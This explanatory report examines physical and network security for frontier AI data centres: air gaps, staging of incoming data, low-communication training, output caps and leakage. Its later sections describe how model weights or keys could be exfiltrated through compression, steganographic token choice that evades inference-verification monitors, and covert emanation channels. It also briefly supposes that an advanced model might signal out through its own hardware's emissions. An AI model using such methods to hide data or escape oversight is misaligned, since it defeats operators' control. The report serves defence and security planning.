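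The draft also requires hardened and alarmed conduit for traffic that leaves a Weight Enclave and then the Red Zone. This is stricter than the usual SCIF rule, which requires such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. The conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly across a continent, so a long line has to rely mostly on encryption.

Thiergart and colleagues are not sure whether even several approved encryption devices in series could keep a state out, or whether the commercial grade they specify is good enough. The US National Security Agency certifies a higher grade, but only the government and its contractors have access to it, which gives a state programme an advantage over a private company. The devices also make the connection less reliable, because a secure one blocks all traffic when it fails. If each is out of action 0.1% of the time, the connection is down for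 about nine hours a year with one device and nearly 18 with two in series.

An attacker who broke the encryption would probably not get the weights, because the enclave's output cap still applies and large transfers go by courier. He could read code, results and discussions among researchers, and he might be able to send malicious traffic into the network. A long line therefore puts algorithmic insights at greater risk than weights. A company that cares mainly about weights might accept that risk, but one that wants to keep its methods secret should hesitate.

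The draft also describes the Weight Enclaves as air-gapped, but code and requests enter them, and results leave, over a narrow, controlled connection to the SL5 Network. RAND's inference site doesn't meet the strict definition either, since data diodes pass data automatically. Of the designs discussed here, only RAND's isolated store for weights outside production use and a single-site SL5 Network clearly have an air gap around them.

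An operator could avoid the dispute over long lines by putting the offices beside the accelerators, but its researchers would then have to live near the site. Developers choose sites largely for their power supply, and few places with a gigawatt of spare power already have AI researchers living nearby.

### What existing standards leave out

Guo and Tomlinson conclude that there are no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for the security of AI data centres. Their draft for NIST, which was open for public comment until 25 September 2026, is a first step towards such a standard. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate effort. Those omissions include nearly everything in the outer half of the SL5 design.

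The draft mentions physical air gaps only in passing, as something operators sometimes need to keep training data clean and legally compliant. It also notes that some high-security sites may cap the flow of data in and out, but neither remark is detailed enough to build from.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the commonly used standards were not designed to secure AI training. It treats the sites that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold weights, algorithms and data so valuable together that capable states and sophisticated insiders will target them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report drawing on 21 experts, also finds no standard specific to AI data centres and proposes introducing one in phases. It recommends that the US government set up a way to share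 threat intelligence with the companies, which would help with a weakness that building standards can't fix.

The SL5 Standard shows some of the gaps in detail because it consists of additions to the existing NIST catalogue. The original rule on data theft requires an organisation to prevent it and to run tests, and suggests tools such as traffic monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical cap on output that works even when the monitoring fails. They also extend the rules on malicious code to cover poisoned training data, and require accelerators to protect their memory from the servers that host them. The older rules did not single out these dangers because they were written for general-purpose computer systems.

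Work to fill the gaps has begun. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST (2026) scheduled talks on both the SL5 Standard and a RAND standard for SL3 at a workshop in July. The SL3 work may matter to more companies in the near term, because few developers have likely reached even that level. Until official standards exist, a buyer who asks a contractor for an SL5 building can't assume they both mean the same thing.

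### Why a finished building is hard to convert

Thiergart and colleagues write that the capabilities in their draft can't be retrofitted on short notice. They want designers to build protection against emanations into the structure from the start, as far as possible, and to consider the outer rings of security when choosing the site. A data centre next to a public road can't easily add a wide guarded zone later.

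The continuous barrier is probably the hardest part to add to an existing building. Large pipes and power lines enter an AI data hall at many points to cool and power the accelerators. Engineers can route them through a few shielded openings in a new building, but in a finished one they would have to find each opening, close it or fit it with a filter, and test the whole shell, because a single gap can let radio signals out. A converted building would also still contain anything that someone hid in it during construction.

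Much of this work would interrupt training. If the accelerators have a useful life of three to five years, a six-month shutdown wastes 10% to 17% of it while rivals keep training. An operator could convert one hall at a time, but builders would then be working beside its most sensitive machines.

Some features cannot be retrofitted. A chip maker has to include an accelerator's security functions before it finalises the design, so a site full of older accelerators would have to replace them. Guo and Tomlinson argue generally for designing security in from the beginning because it costs less than fixing problems later. Neither they nor Thiergart and colleagues estimate the cost of a conversion, so the case against retrofitting rests on engineering judgement rather than experience with converted AI sites.

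These delays seem to rule out the Task Force's six-month target for putting SL5 in place, unless a company builds the shielded halls, orders suitable chips and trains its staff well before it knows whether it will need them. RAND similarly advises any organisation that has to climb several security levels in a few years to begin the slowest measures of the higher levels while still completing the lower ones.

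A company that already has an ordinary data centre could start smaller, with a shielded room for stored weights or for a few racks that run a finished model. Such a room needs far fewer openings than a full training hall and could go into part of an existing building. However, the training runs and the working copies of the weights would remain in the unprotected hall.

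## How would researchers work without an outside connection?

Researchers at AI companies depend on the internet for most of what they do. They download data and code, ask suppliers to diagnose faulty machines, work from home and sell access to the finished model. An air-gapped site needs a substitute for each of these. Moving data in is usually cheap and quick, but checking it, keeping software up to date and waiting for approvals take much longer.

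### Carrying data across the gap

Even a very large collection of text is physically small. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens, stored at four bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes (TB), which fits on four 20 TB disks. Video takes up far more space, but 10 petabytes of it would still fit on 500 of these disks in the back of a van. The table compares how long one scanner would take to check such deliveries, assuming a speed of 1 gigabyte (GB) per second.

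| Delivery | Size | 20 TB disks | One scanner | Twenty scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion tokens of text | 80 TB | 4 | 22 hours | about 1 hour |
| One billion web pages of 100 kilobytes each | 100 TB | 5 | 28 hours | about 1.5 hours |
| Video archive | 10,000 TB | 500 | 116 days | about 6 days |

The scanning speed is an assumption, and probably too high for video, because software has to decode compressed footage before examining it. Still, an operator can shorten the wait by buying more scanners.

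To bring files in, staff outside would download them, record a fingerprint of each and write them to new disks. A courier would take the disks to a staging area, which Thiergart and colleagues require to be physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools there would examine everything a model might read, including text, code, images, audio and configuration files. Files that pass could go inside, and a cautious operator would first copy them to fresh disks so that no disk from outside is ever connected to an internal machine. Files that fail would stay in quarantine.

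Human review is harder to speed up. Suppose the 20 trillion tokens come in documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the tools wrongly flag one document in 1,000. Reviewers would face 20 million false alarms, which would take about 200 person-years to clear at a minute each. Thiergart and colleagues allow an organisation to review only a sample, as long as it is large enough to show whether the detector works. With training text, the operator could discard the rest of the flagged documents and lose only 0.1% of the corpus.

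Checking would also continue after the first scan. Thiergart and colleagues want the operator to record which version of the detector screened each file, so that staff can scan old data again when detection improves significantly. Rescanning the text would take about a day. But if the detector improved twice a year, a single scanner would be busy nearly two-thirds of the time rescanning the same video archive. Even repeated scanning would not catch all poisoned data.

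### Software, patches and repairs

Code libraries take up much less space than training data, but an operator can't discard a suspicious library if the training program needs it. Transformer Lab's *air gapped systems*, the documentation of an open-source research tool, notes that software written in Python, the main language of AI research, often relies on a live connection to fetch the other packages it needs. The usual substitute is a mirror, an internal copy of the public package collection. Researchers install packages from the mirror as they would from the internet, but it contains only those that someone has already brought in and approved.

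Keeping the mirror current takes continual work. If a site used 2,000 packages, each with one update a month, and a reviewer spent half an hour on each update, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of six or seven full-time staff. Even then, half an hour is too short to find a well-hidden backdoor. Most operators would therefore update in batches and skip many versions. Researchers would work with older software, and known security flaws would stay unpatched longer, though an attacker would first have to get inside to exploit them.

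Updates can also break things by accident. Allganize, a company that installs AI software on customers' own servers, describes an incompatibility in a document parser that made every PDF containing a chart disappear from a search index. Nobody noticed until users could no longer find their financial reports. Engineers fixed the fault within a working day, but the company advises treating every outside upgrade at an air-gapped site as harmful until tested. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* warns that many security products check their licences and fetch descriptions of new attacks over the internet, so they slowly become less useful without a connection. Both companies sell products for air-gapped sites and have an interest in making the problem sound difficult, but an operator can easily check these claims.

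The buyer would have to negotiate licences that work offline and have someone carry in the attack descriptions, perhaps daily. These small, urgent deliveries need a faster route through staging than bulk training data, such as a video archive. Otherwise a security patch could wait weeks in the queue.

Manufacturers often diagnose faulty machines remotely, but an isolated site would need its own trained technicians. Under the SL5 draft, a custodian would have to escort any visiting engineer and log everything the engineer did. The operator would have to inspect diagnostic files for secrets before sending them to the manufacturer, and might never let a faulty part that had held weights leave the site.

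### Staff, agents, evaluators and customers

Anyone who needed the protected network would have to work on site. Staff could keep an ordinary computer outside the secure area for email and browsing. They could read new papers there immediately, but would have to request a transfer to bring a paper's code or data inside. An overnight delivery of new papers and documentation to the protected network would meet much of the need for outside material, and a copy of Wikipedia's text is small enough to fit on a memory stick.

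AI agents that use the web are harder to provide for. An agent can search a stored copy of a billion pages, but a stored page can't accept an order, send a confirmation or change its layout overnight. To train an agent for such tasks, engineers would have to build working imitations of websites inside the air-gapped facility. They could test the agent on real websites only by taking it outside. This would matter less to a developer that wanted its models mainly for internal research than to one that sold a shopping assistant.

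Outside evaluators, such as government institutes that test models for dangerous abilities, would have to visit the site with an escort or rely on staff to run their tests. Evaluators often try jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards, and Thiergart and colleagues tell operators to screen incoming evaluation data for them. A good set of tests would therefore trigger that screening and need manual approval. The developer would also control which results left the building, so the evaluators would have to agree with it in advance on what they could publish.

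Customers could not reach the protected model, since the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible systems. The rules apply only to models that the company has designated as needing SL5 protection, so it could keep selling access to a weaker model from an ordinary data centre. That model would have only ordinary protection, and the company would have to divide its accelerators between the two sites. It would also no longer learn from customers' use of its best model, which can reveal failures that its own testers never thought of.

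Thiergart and colleagues forecast that in-house research will come to outweigh sales, basing this partly on OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Until such research led to a product, investors who accept secrecy or a government would have to pay for it.

### Training one model at several sites

Dividing the largest training run between several sites would avoid the limits of one site's power supply, but the machines have to communicate very often. *Agora* (2026) explains that a model too large for one accelerator has to be split across many, which work in lockstep and exchange data over a very fast network. Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the shortest links, often inside a single server, and try to send the rest while the calculations are running.

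A daily courier could easily carry a full copy of a trillion-weight model, which is 2 TB. But in ordinary training, the sites would have to exchange it at every step. If a step took ten seconds, they would need a connection of 1.6 terabits per second, while a daily courier would deliver a copy only once every 8,640 steps.

Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. Its best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the basic procedure:

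1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model, whose weights are θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. Site m ends with weights θ<sub>m</sub>.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives θ − θ<sub>m</sub>.
4. A coordinator averages these differences over all M sites: Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θ<sub>m</sub>).
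5. The coordinator uses Δ to update the old weights and sends the result to every site for the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so their average, Δ, is 0.08. The simplest update is θ − Δ, or 0.92, the average of the two new values. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds and produces much better models than plain averaging. With both methods, the sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step.

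*Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the original DiLoCo experiments used models of 60 million to 400 million weights on at most eight accelerators. Researchers have since scaled the method up considerably, and the results depend on the size of the model and the set-up.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues matched ordinary training with models of up to 9 billion weights. Their version sends the model in 24 fragments, one per step, so each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps. No site has to wait for a slow or broken one. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In the team's simulations, eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, against 198 for conventional training.

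In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), volunteers could join and leave freely, and at most 20 copies of the model trained at once. The copies exchanged heavily compressed updates every 30 steps. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model that had seen nearly twice as much text. The data and training recipes differed, so this is not a clean comparison of the two methods. In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues called theirs the largest training run of its kind.

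The model was still far from the frontier. Training it took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, by the common rule of thumb of six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) quotes an estimate of 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5, about 140 times as many.

Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*. They trained a model of 0.6 billion weights on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart. It reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for the same model trained in one place. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. They conclude that training across sites is "operational rather than competitive", meaning that it works but they would not choose it if one machine were big enough. The model's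 small size may explain part of the gap. Rahman's analysis of earlier experiments suggests that averaging copies of a model does less harm as models grow, and a frontier model would be over a thousand times larger.

None of these runs exchanged data as rarely as once a day. Palanciyan and colleagues normally used 100 steps per round. They also timed rounds of up to 2,000 steps, the longest taking about an hour, and they warn that longer rounds let the copies drift further apart. In the example above, a daily courier would mean rounds of 8,640 steps. A 100-day run would then have only about 100 exchanges, whereas the Covenant-72B copies had made more than 3,000 by the later part of their training.

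Rahman estimates the efficiency that remains when copies exchange updates infrequently. For a model of 250 billion weights, it is roughly 1 − 0.05 × log<sub>10</sub>(H), where H is the number of steps per round. This gives 91% to 92% for rounds of 50 steps and about 80% for rounds of 8,640. A 20% loss might be acceptable to a developer that had no other way of reaching a second power supply. But rounds of 8,640 steps are far longer than those Rahman modelled, and the copies might drift so far apart that averaging them no longer produced a useful model.

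The SL5 Standard bans direct links between Weight Enclaves, so updates could not be sent between them by wire, even if compressed. The output cap is a further obstacle. Lidin and colleagues transmitted only one value in 64, using 14 bits for each value and its position. With that compression, a trillion-weight model would produce updates of about 27 GB, which a connection of 1 gigabit per second could send in less than four minutes. But about 75 of these updates would equal the size of the full 2 TB model, so a cap that allowed frequent exchange would not prevent theft for long.

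Thiergart and colleagues suggest the daily exchange for reinforcement learning, where it looks more plausible. Much of that work is having the model attempt problems and grading the attempts. A second site could do this with the previous day's copy of the model, although its attempts would be slightly out of date. Rahman also considers reinforcement learning easier to distribute than the initial training. The couriers would still carry updates or weights between sites every day, and each journey would need protection.

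A developer could also keep each training run at one site. One site could train the main model while another tested earlier versions or ran smaller experiments, with a courier delivering a new copy of the model every week or so. This would use the power at both sites without relying on an untested training method, but the largest run could be no larger than one site could support.

### How much slower would research be?

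Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much an air gap slows AI research. The SL5 team is building mock data centres with leading developers. Its project page at MATS lists benchmarking researchers' productivity behind an air gap as work for new recruits, so its engineers evidently don't have a satisfactory figure yet.

*Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, OrangeSlices AI's trade-press account of a panel on the US Department of Energy's laboratories, reports the view that complete air-gapping keeps data secure but "stalls the mission". The panellists were arguing for a different architecture that keeps only the most sensitive data in an isolated vault. Google DeepMind has also raised a concern about slower innovation, but neither source gives a figure. The quick uptake of o3 at Los Alamos suggests that isolation may be less of an obstacle, though staff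 there were using a finished model and had long been used to secret networks.

How much an air gap slows research depends on how much of the work has to cross the controlled boundary and how much longer that work takes. If researchers spend a share f of their time on such work, and it takes k times as long as before, the total time grows by a factor of 1 − f + fk. With f at 20% and k at 2, a project takes 1.2 times as long, so research runs about 17% slower, a loss of about two months of progress a year. If the same work takes five times as long, the slowdown is 44%. These values are invented, but a company could measure f and k on its own teams.

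AI workers inside the gap could reduce this loss, since a capable model can supply much of what programmers now look up online. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network mainly for automated research. They suggest, for example, that a protected model could write a high-level plan for an experiment and pass it out of the enclave to weaker models, which would write and run the code on the wider network. The plan is a small file, so it would use very little of the output cap. A company whose models did most of the research this way would lose little by cutting off its human staff's web access.

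The same tools also make isolation more expensive. Programmers increasingly rely on AI products from several companies, and each product would need a contract, an installation inside the air gap and accelerators to run on. A leading developer could use its own model instead. A mid-sized company with a weaker model would have to give up the better ones, because its rivals are unlikely to hand over their weights. Companies that are already behind would therefore probably lose the most from isolation.

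Faster workers also make every fixed delay matter more. If an experiment takes a researcher 40 hours and the security review takes another eight, the review is 17% of the total time. If an AI agent does the same experiment in one hour, the review is 89%. Automated reviewers could keep pace, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker can write code designed to fool a reviewer that is itself a language model. The argument for an internal AI workforce therefore holds only if the company can speed up its checks as much as its experiments without making the checks easier to fool.

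### Preparing before the connection is cut

A developer that doesn't want an air gap yet can make a later move less painful. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online post addressed to chief information security officers, recommends starting with projects that hardly slow anyone down. With employees' consent, the company could log which websites they use for work and look for a replacement for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. For social media, it could give a few staff a separate personal computer and see whether they like the arrangement. Builders could lay the extra network cables years before anyone connects them.

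The post also suggests trying out restrictions while staff can still go back to their old habits. Engineers might try a first version of a controlled system for accessing weights, complain that it is too slow, and return to their normal method while the security team improves it. If the company waited until a serious threat made restrictions necessary, engineers would have to use whatever system the security team could build in a hurry, and the team would be too busy to deal with most of the complaints.

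These preparations do not protect the company in the meantime, because an attacker can still use the live connection. The log of websites could also help an attacker learn what the researchers are working on, so the company would have to guard the log. However, the preparations cost little compared with a shielded building, and the company would learn from them which dependencies are hardest to replace.

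A company could go further and have one research team work offline for a month, with a mirror, a daily delivery and a realistic review queue, while a similar team worked as usual. A month is too short to show the effect on major discoveries, and the offline team would probably get faster with practice. But before committing to a building, the company would learn what share of the work crosses the boundary and how long that work is delayed.

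## How much could leak out of an isolated site?

An isolated site still has to let some information out. Researchers need their test results, couriers carry drives between buildings, and the machines give off heat, noise and radio waves. How long a theft takes depends on the size of the secret and the speed of the channel that carries it:

time to steal = size in bits ÷ channel rate in bits per second

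### Large secrets and small ones

A trillion-weight model takes up 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. The table compares it with a 10 MB archive of source code (about 250,000 lines) and a 256-bit encryption key.

| Channel rate | Weights, 2 TB | Code archive, 10 MB | Key, 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | under a millisecond | immediate |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | under a tenth of a second | immediate |
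| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 80 seconds | under a millisecond |
| 1 kbit/s | 507 years | 22 hours | a quarter of a second |
| 1 bit/s | 507,000 years | 2.5 years | about 4 minutes |

Slowing a site's outbound connection protects large secrets but not small ones. If an operator cut the connection from 1 Gbit/s to 1 kbit/s, stealing the weights would take centuries instead of an afternoon, but a spy could still send out the code archive in a day. A one-page description of a new training method, about 3 kilobytes, would take 24 seconds to send, and a researcher could also memorize it.

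Accidental connections are also a serious danger. Many secret government networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. Most were presumably brief or slow, but a forgotten 1 Gbit/s cable could carry the whole model out in an afternoon if an attacker was ready to use it.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

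A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. Developers already compress models up to fourfold to make them cheaper to run, but those versions have to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further and repair the damage later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much smaller such a copy can be.

The method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. It then compresses the remaining error the same way, up to four times. To recover the model, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains them a little further.

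Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight. They then trained it on a billion tokens to recover lost accuracy, about 0.01% of the number used to train the original. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ended up only 1.6% below the original's. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

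They also claim that attackers could reach 100-fold compression, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found that larger models were easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B's weights stayed close to the originals even when compressed to 0.1 bits each. That result measures the error in the weights, not how well a rebuilt model works.

| Compression | File size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
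| None | 2 TB | 185 days | 507 years |
| 4-fold | 500 GB | 46 days | 127 years |
| 16-fold | 125 GB | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100-fold | 20 GB | 2 days | 5 years |

A shorter theft is also harder to catch. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack each day, the thief's chance of going unnoticed for T days is (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>. With an illustrative p of 1%, a 185-day theft would succeed 16% of the time, and a 12-day theft 89% of the time.

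Compression would be harder inside a Weight Enclave than in the experiment. The thief would have to run a large calculation on the weights using machines that accept only signed code, without anyone noticing the missing computing time. Even so, RAND advises defenders to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the actual file size, partly because a thief might need only some of them. Many models consist of specialised parts called experts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous abilities.

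Brown and colleagues also studied possible defences, including ways to make weights harder to compress. They favoured forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that help investigators trace a stolen copy. Watermarks take few resources to add, but they don't prevent theft, and they would help little against a state that used the model in secret.

### Why a stolen key can be enough

A thief with an encrypted copy of the weights can't use it without the key, and a 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, far too many to try. But if the key leaks, he can decrypt the whole model, even if the site's output was too slow to carry its 2 TB.

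The file and the key can leave by different routes. A thief might copy a courier's encrypted drive, steal a backup or recover a disk that someone failed to destroy. He could keep the file for years while he looked for the key, which is small enough to leave over a very slow channel. RAND gives the example of DVD copy protection. Millions of people already owned the encrypted discs, so the accidental exposure of a decryption key permanently broke the protection.

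Many of RAND's experts thought an attacker could never extract a full set of weights from the signals a computer leaks, but RAND warns that those signals could reveal a key that decrypts the weights or lets the attacker log in.

An operator can reduce this danger by using a different key for every shipment, so that one leaked key opens only one drive. Thiergart and colleagues require each accelerator in an enclave to keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read. The chip still has to decrypt the weights to use them, so this arrangement depends on the chip's resistance to tampering.

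### Limits on the output

Model weights are so large that an operator can protect them by limiting the total amount of data that leaves the site. The online post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that a low enough limit might stop an attacker with full control of a developer's servers, even while the developer kept serving customers. The limit is easy to enforce because the equipment only has to count the data, without interpreting it.

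The SL5 Standard's output cap on Weight Enclaves is a limit of this kind. Hardware has to enforce it, because an attacker who controlled the servers could switch off a software limit. RAND suggests using cables that can't carry data faster than the cap allows. The cap protects the weights only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need to take out. Thiergart and colleagues require other protections when it isn't.

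The draft leaves the right threshold as an open question. RAND proposed several thresholds in 2024. The table applies them to a 2 TB model and adds 1 Mbit/s for comparison.

| Limit | Average rate | Time to leak 2 TB | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1% of the weights' size a year, for researchers who run their own code | 5 kbit/s | 100 years | about 6 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights' size a year, over all connections together | 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 15 months |
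| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network, including disks | about 150 kbit/s | 3.3 years | 2.5 months |
| Comparison: 1 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 12 days |

RAND's SL5 limit looks looser than its SL4 limit because it is a fixed amount regardless of model size. It also includes material that people carry out, which several reviewers must approve. The SL4 limit on network connections still applies at SL5.

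At 4 bytes per token, a limit of 1 Mbit/s allows about 31,000 tokens a second, enough text to keep more than 5,000 people reading without a break. If AI agents each wrote 80 tokens a second, only about 390 could send all their output across the boundary. RAND's SL4 limit would allow only about ten.

Operators can make better use of the available capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. If the reasoning made up 90% of the text, ten times as many agents could work within the same limit.

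RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly restrict legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. RAND doesn't settle the dispute, but part of the answer probably depends on what the site does. A public service may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and at 1,000 GB a day its normal traffic averages 93 Mbit/s. A limit low enough to protect a 2 TB model would leave it with almost no customers. An isolated research site has no customers, so it can accept a much lower limit. Research on compression since 2024 has strengthened the critics' other objection, that the limits are ineffective.

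Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was using egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. The limit isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing the weights would take. Because Anthropic serves customers online, it can't lower the limit nearly as far as an isolated site could.

The answers that an output limit lets through can also be valuable. At 1 Mbit/s, a spy could collect 2.7 billion tokens a day and train an imitation of the model on them. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original, but they may still be worth having.

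### Checking what the output contains

An operator can also examine the content of the output. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* distinguishes systems that measure only the amount and rate of communication from network taps, which record the content and can check it by rerunning the work on other machines. Engineers have built prototypes of these taps.

The main difficulty is steganography, which means hiding data in something that looks innocent. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. An attacker who controls the server could instead choose tokens to encode data, such as "large" for a 1 and "big" for a 0. The answer would still read naturally, so a filter that looked for strange text would probably miss it.

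Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a way to catch this:

1. The server generates its random numbers from a known starting value, called a seed.
2. A separate, trusted computer receives the question, the answer and the seed.
3. This computer runs the model again and works out which tokens the server should have chosen.
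4. If the answer contains too many unlikely choices, the system raises an alarm.

The two computers won't always agree, even when nobody is cheating, because small rounding differences can change which token scores highest. An attacker can hide a little data among these differences. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because a computer can process a finished text all at once, typically with three to ten times the throughput.

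For a 30-billion-weight model, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the share of the output that could carry stolen data to below 0.5%. By their estimate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service sending out 1,000 GB a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The check forces a thief to send data slowly to avoid being caught, but it can't stop all data from leaking.

The two defences work well together. If the same 0.5% applied to a channel limited to 1 Mbit/s, the thief would have only 5 kbit/s. At that rate, the full 2 TB would take about 100 years to steal and a 16-fold compressed copy about six years, but the 10 MB code archive would still take only four and a half hours.

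*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that an operator can check after every answer, with the total chance of a false alarm staying below a chosen level however long the test runs. Across four models, it quickly caught attackers who ignored the seed. Some attackers who accounted for the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for at least 250 answers.

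Such a leak is far too slow to steal a model's weights. At 0.03 bits per token and 31,000 tokens per second, leaking 2 TB would take more than 500 years. But a 256-bit key would need only about 8,500 tokens, so 250 answers of 100 tokens each could carry nearly three keys. The best defence is therefore to keep keys away from the machines that generate the answers.

These checks cover only text that a model writes. A training site also sends out test scores, charts and logs, which nobody can recreate from a seed. An operator would have to repeat the whole experiment to check them exactly. Otherwise, the operator could round the numbers to leave less room for hidden data.

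### Emanations and covert channels

Machines also leak information through emanations. The changing electrical currents in a working processor produce faint radio waves, sounds and variations in the power supply. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. Another team identified passwords from a mobile phone recording of someone typing.

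A covert channel needs more preparation. Malicious software already inside the machine changes the machine's emanations to send a message to a nearby receiver, for example by making the machine slightly louder for a 1 and quieter for a 0. The attacker therefore has to get software into the machine and a receiver close to it, which is much harder than breaking into an ordinary office network.

RAND's examples include internal speakers that send ultrasound, a disk cable that acts as a radio aerial at 6 GHz and a memory connection that produces a Wi-Fi signal at 2.4 GHz. RAND also cites Mordechai Guri, an Israeli researcher who has demonstrated many such channels with his colleagues. The table gives the highest rates from five of their published experiments and how long each would take to send a key or the code archive.

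| Class | Source of the signal | Highest rate | Receiver | 256-bit key | 10 MB archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Display cable | 480 bit/s | Phone up to 7 m away | half a second | 2 days |
| Power line | Changes in a computer's power use | 1,000 bit/s | Probe on the cable supplying the computer | a quarter of a second | 22 hours |
| Sound | Cooling fan | 900 bits an hour | Phone up to 8 m away | 17 minutes | 10 years |
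| Light | Disk activity light | 4,000 bit/s | Sensor with a clear view | under a tenth of a second | 5.6 hours |
| Heat | Processor | 8 bits an hour | Second computer up to 40 cm away | 32 hours | over 1,000 years |

Even the fastest of these would need about 127 years to send 2 TB. The maximum rate isn't always possible at the maximum distance, because the signal weakens with distance and the sender has to slow down. With the power line, the rate fell to 10 bit/s when the team measured at the building's main electrical panel.

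Most of these experiments used ordinary desktop computers in offices or laboratories, so they can't show how well the same methods would work at a large AI site. A data hall contains thousands of machines, and their fans and power supplies would drown out a faint signal from one of them. However, software that controlled a whole training run could make thousands of accelerators change their power use together, producing a much stronger signal that might be detected from farther away.

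Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced model could send messages by controlling its own machines' radio emissions. The model would need a reason to do so, fine control over the hardware and a receiver outside the site. Nobody has shown that a current model could do this at a real site. The defence is the same as against a human attacker.

### What shielding can achieve

A continuous metal shell reflects and absorbs radio waves. The SL5 draft requires a 100-decibel reduction for racks from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, a range that includes both radio channels in RAND's examples. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a 100-decibel reduction is equivalent to moving the receiver 100,000 times farther away. A phone 7 metres from the shielded machine would receive a signal as weak as it would 700 kilometres away without the shielding.

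Like the building's shell, real racks are harder to seal than this calculation suggests, because they need openings for power, cooling and data, and a door that staff can open for repairs. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether every protected rack needs the full 100 decibels of shielding or could use less. They see the shielding around the building as the main barrier to the outside, and the shielded racks as a second layer in case a receiver is already indoors.

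Radio shielding doesn't stop data from leaving through the power cable. Filters and power conditioning smooth out the fast changes in power draw that could carry data, but slower changes are harder to hide when a site draws hundreds of megawatts. Opaque walls block light, and soundproofing weakens noise. Heat has to leave the building, but it changes so slowly that it could carry little more than an encryption key.

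Some of the most useful measures are simple. RAND recommends removing speakers, cameras and Wi-Fi parts from machines that hold weights, and banning phones nearby. In the experiments with radio and fan noise, the receiving phone had to be within 8 metres, which at an SL5 site would normally put it inside the Red Zone. An attacker might instead use a computer on the other side of a wall, so the operator should also keep Black Zone offices some distance from the protected machines.

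For SL5, RAND recommends adding random noise and time delays to make leaked signals harder to interpret. It also recommends that a model take the same time over every answer, because differences in timing can reveal something about the calculation. This wastes computing power, since easy questions have to take as long as the hardest one.

Intelligence services have used emanations for decades. The CIA studied the signals from an Egyptian cipher machine and then listened to it with microphones in an office below the embassy. A US Navy manual from 1988 states that foreign governments continually attack secure communications sites to exploit such signals. None of RAND's examples of emanation attacks or covert channels involves a data centre. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a spy service would keep a successful method secret, and a victim might never notice a receiver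 that only listens.

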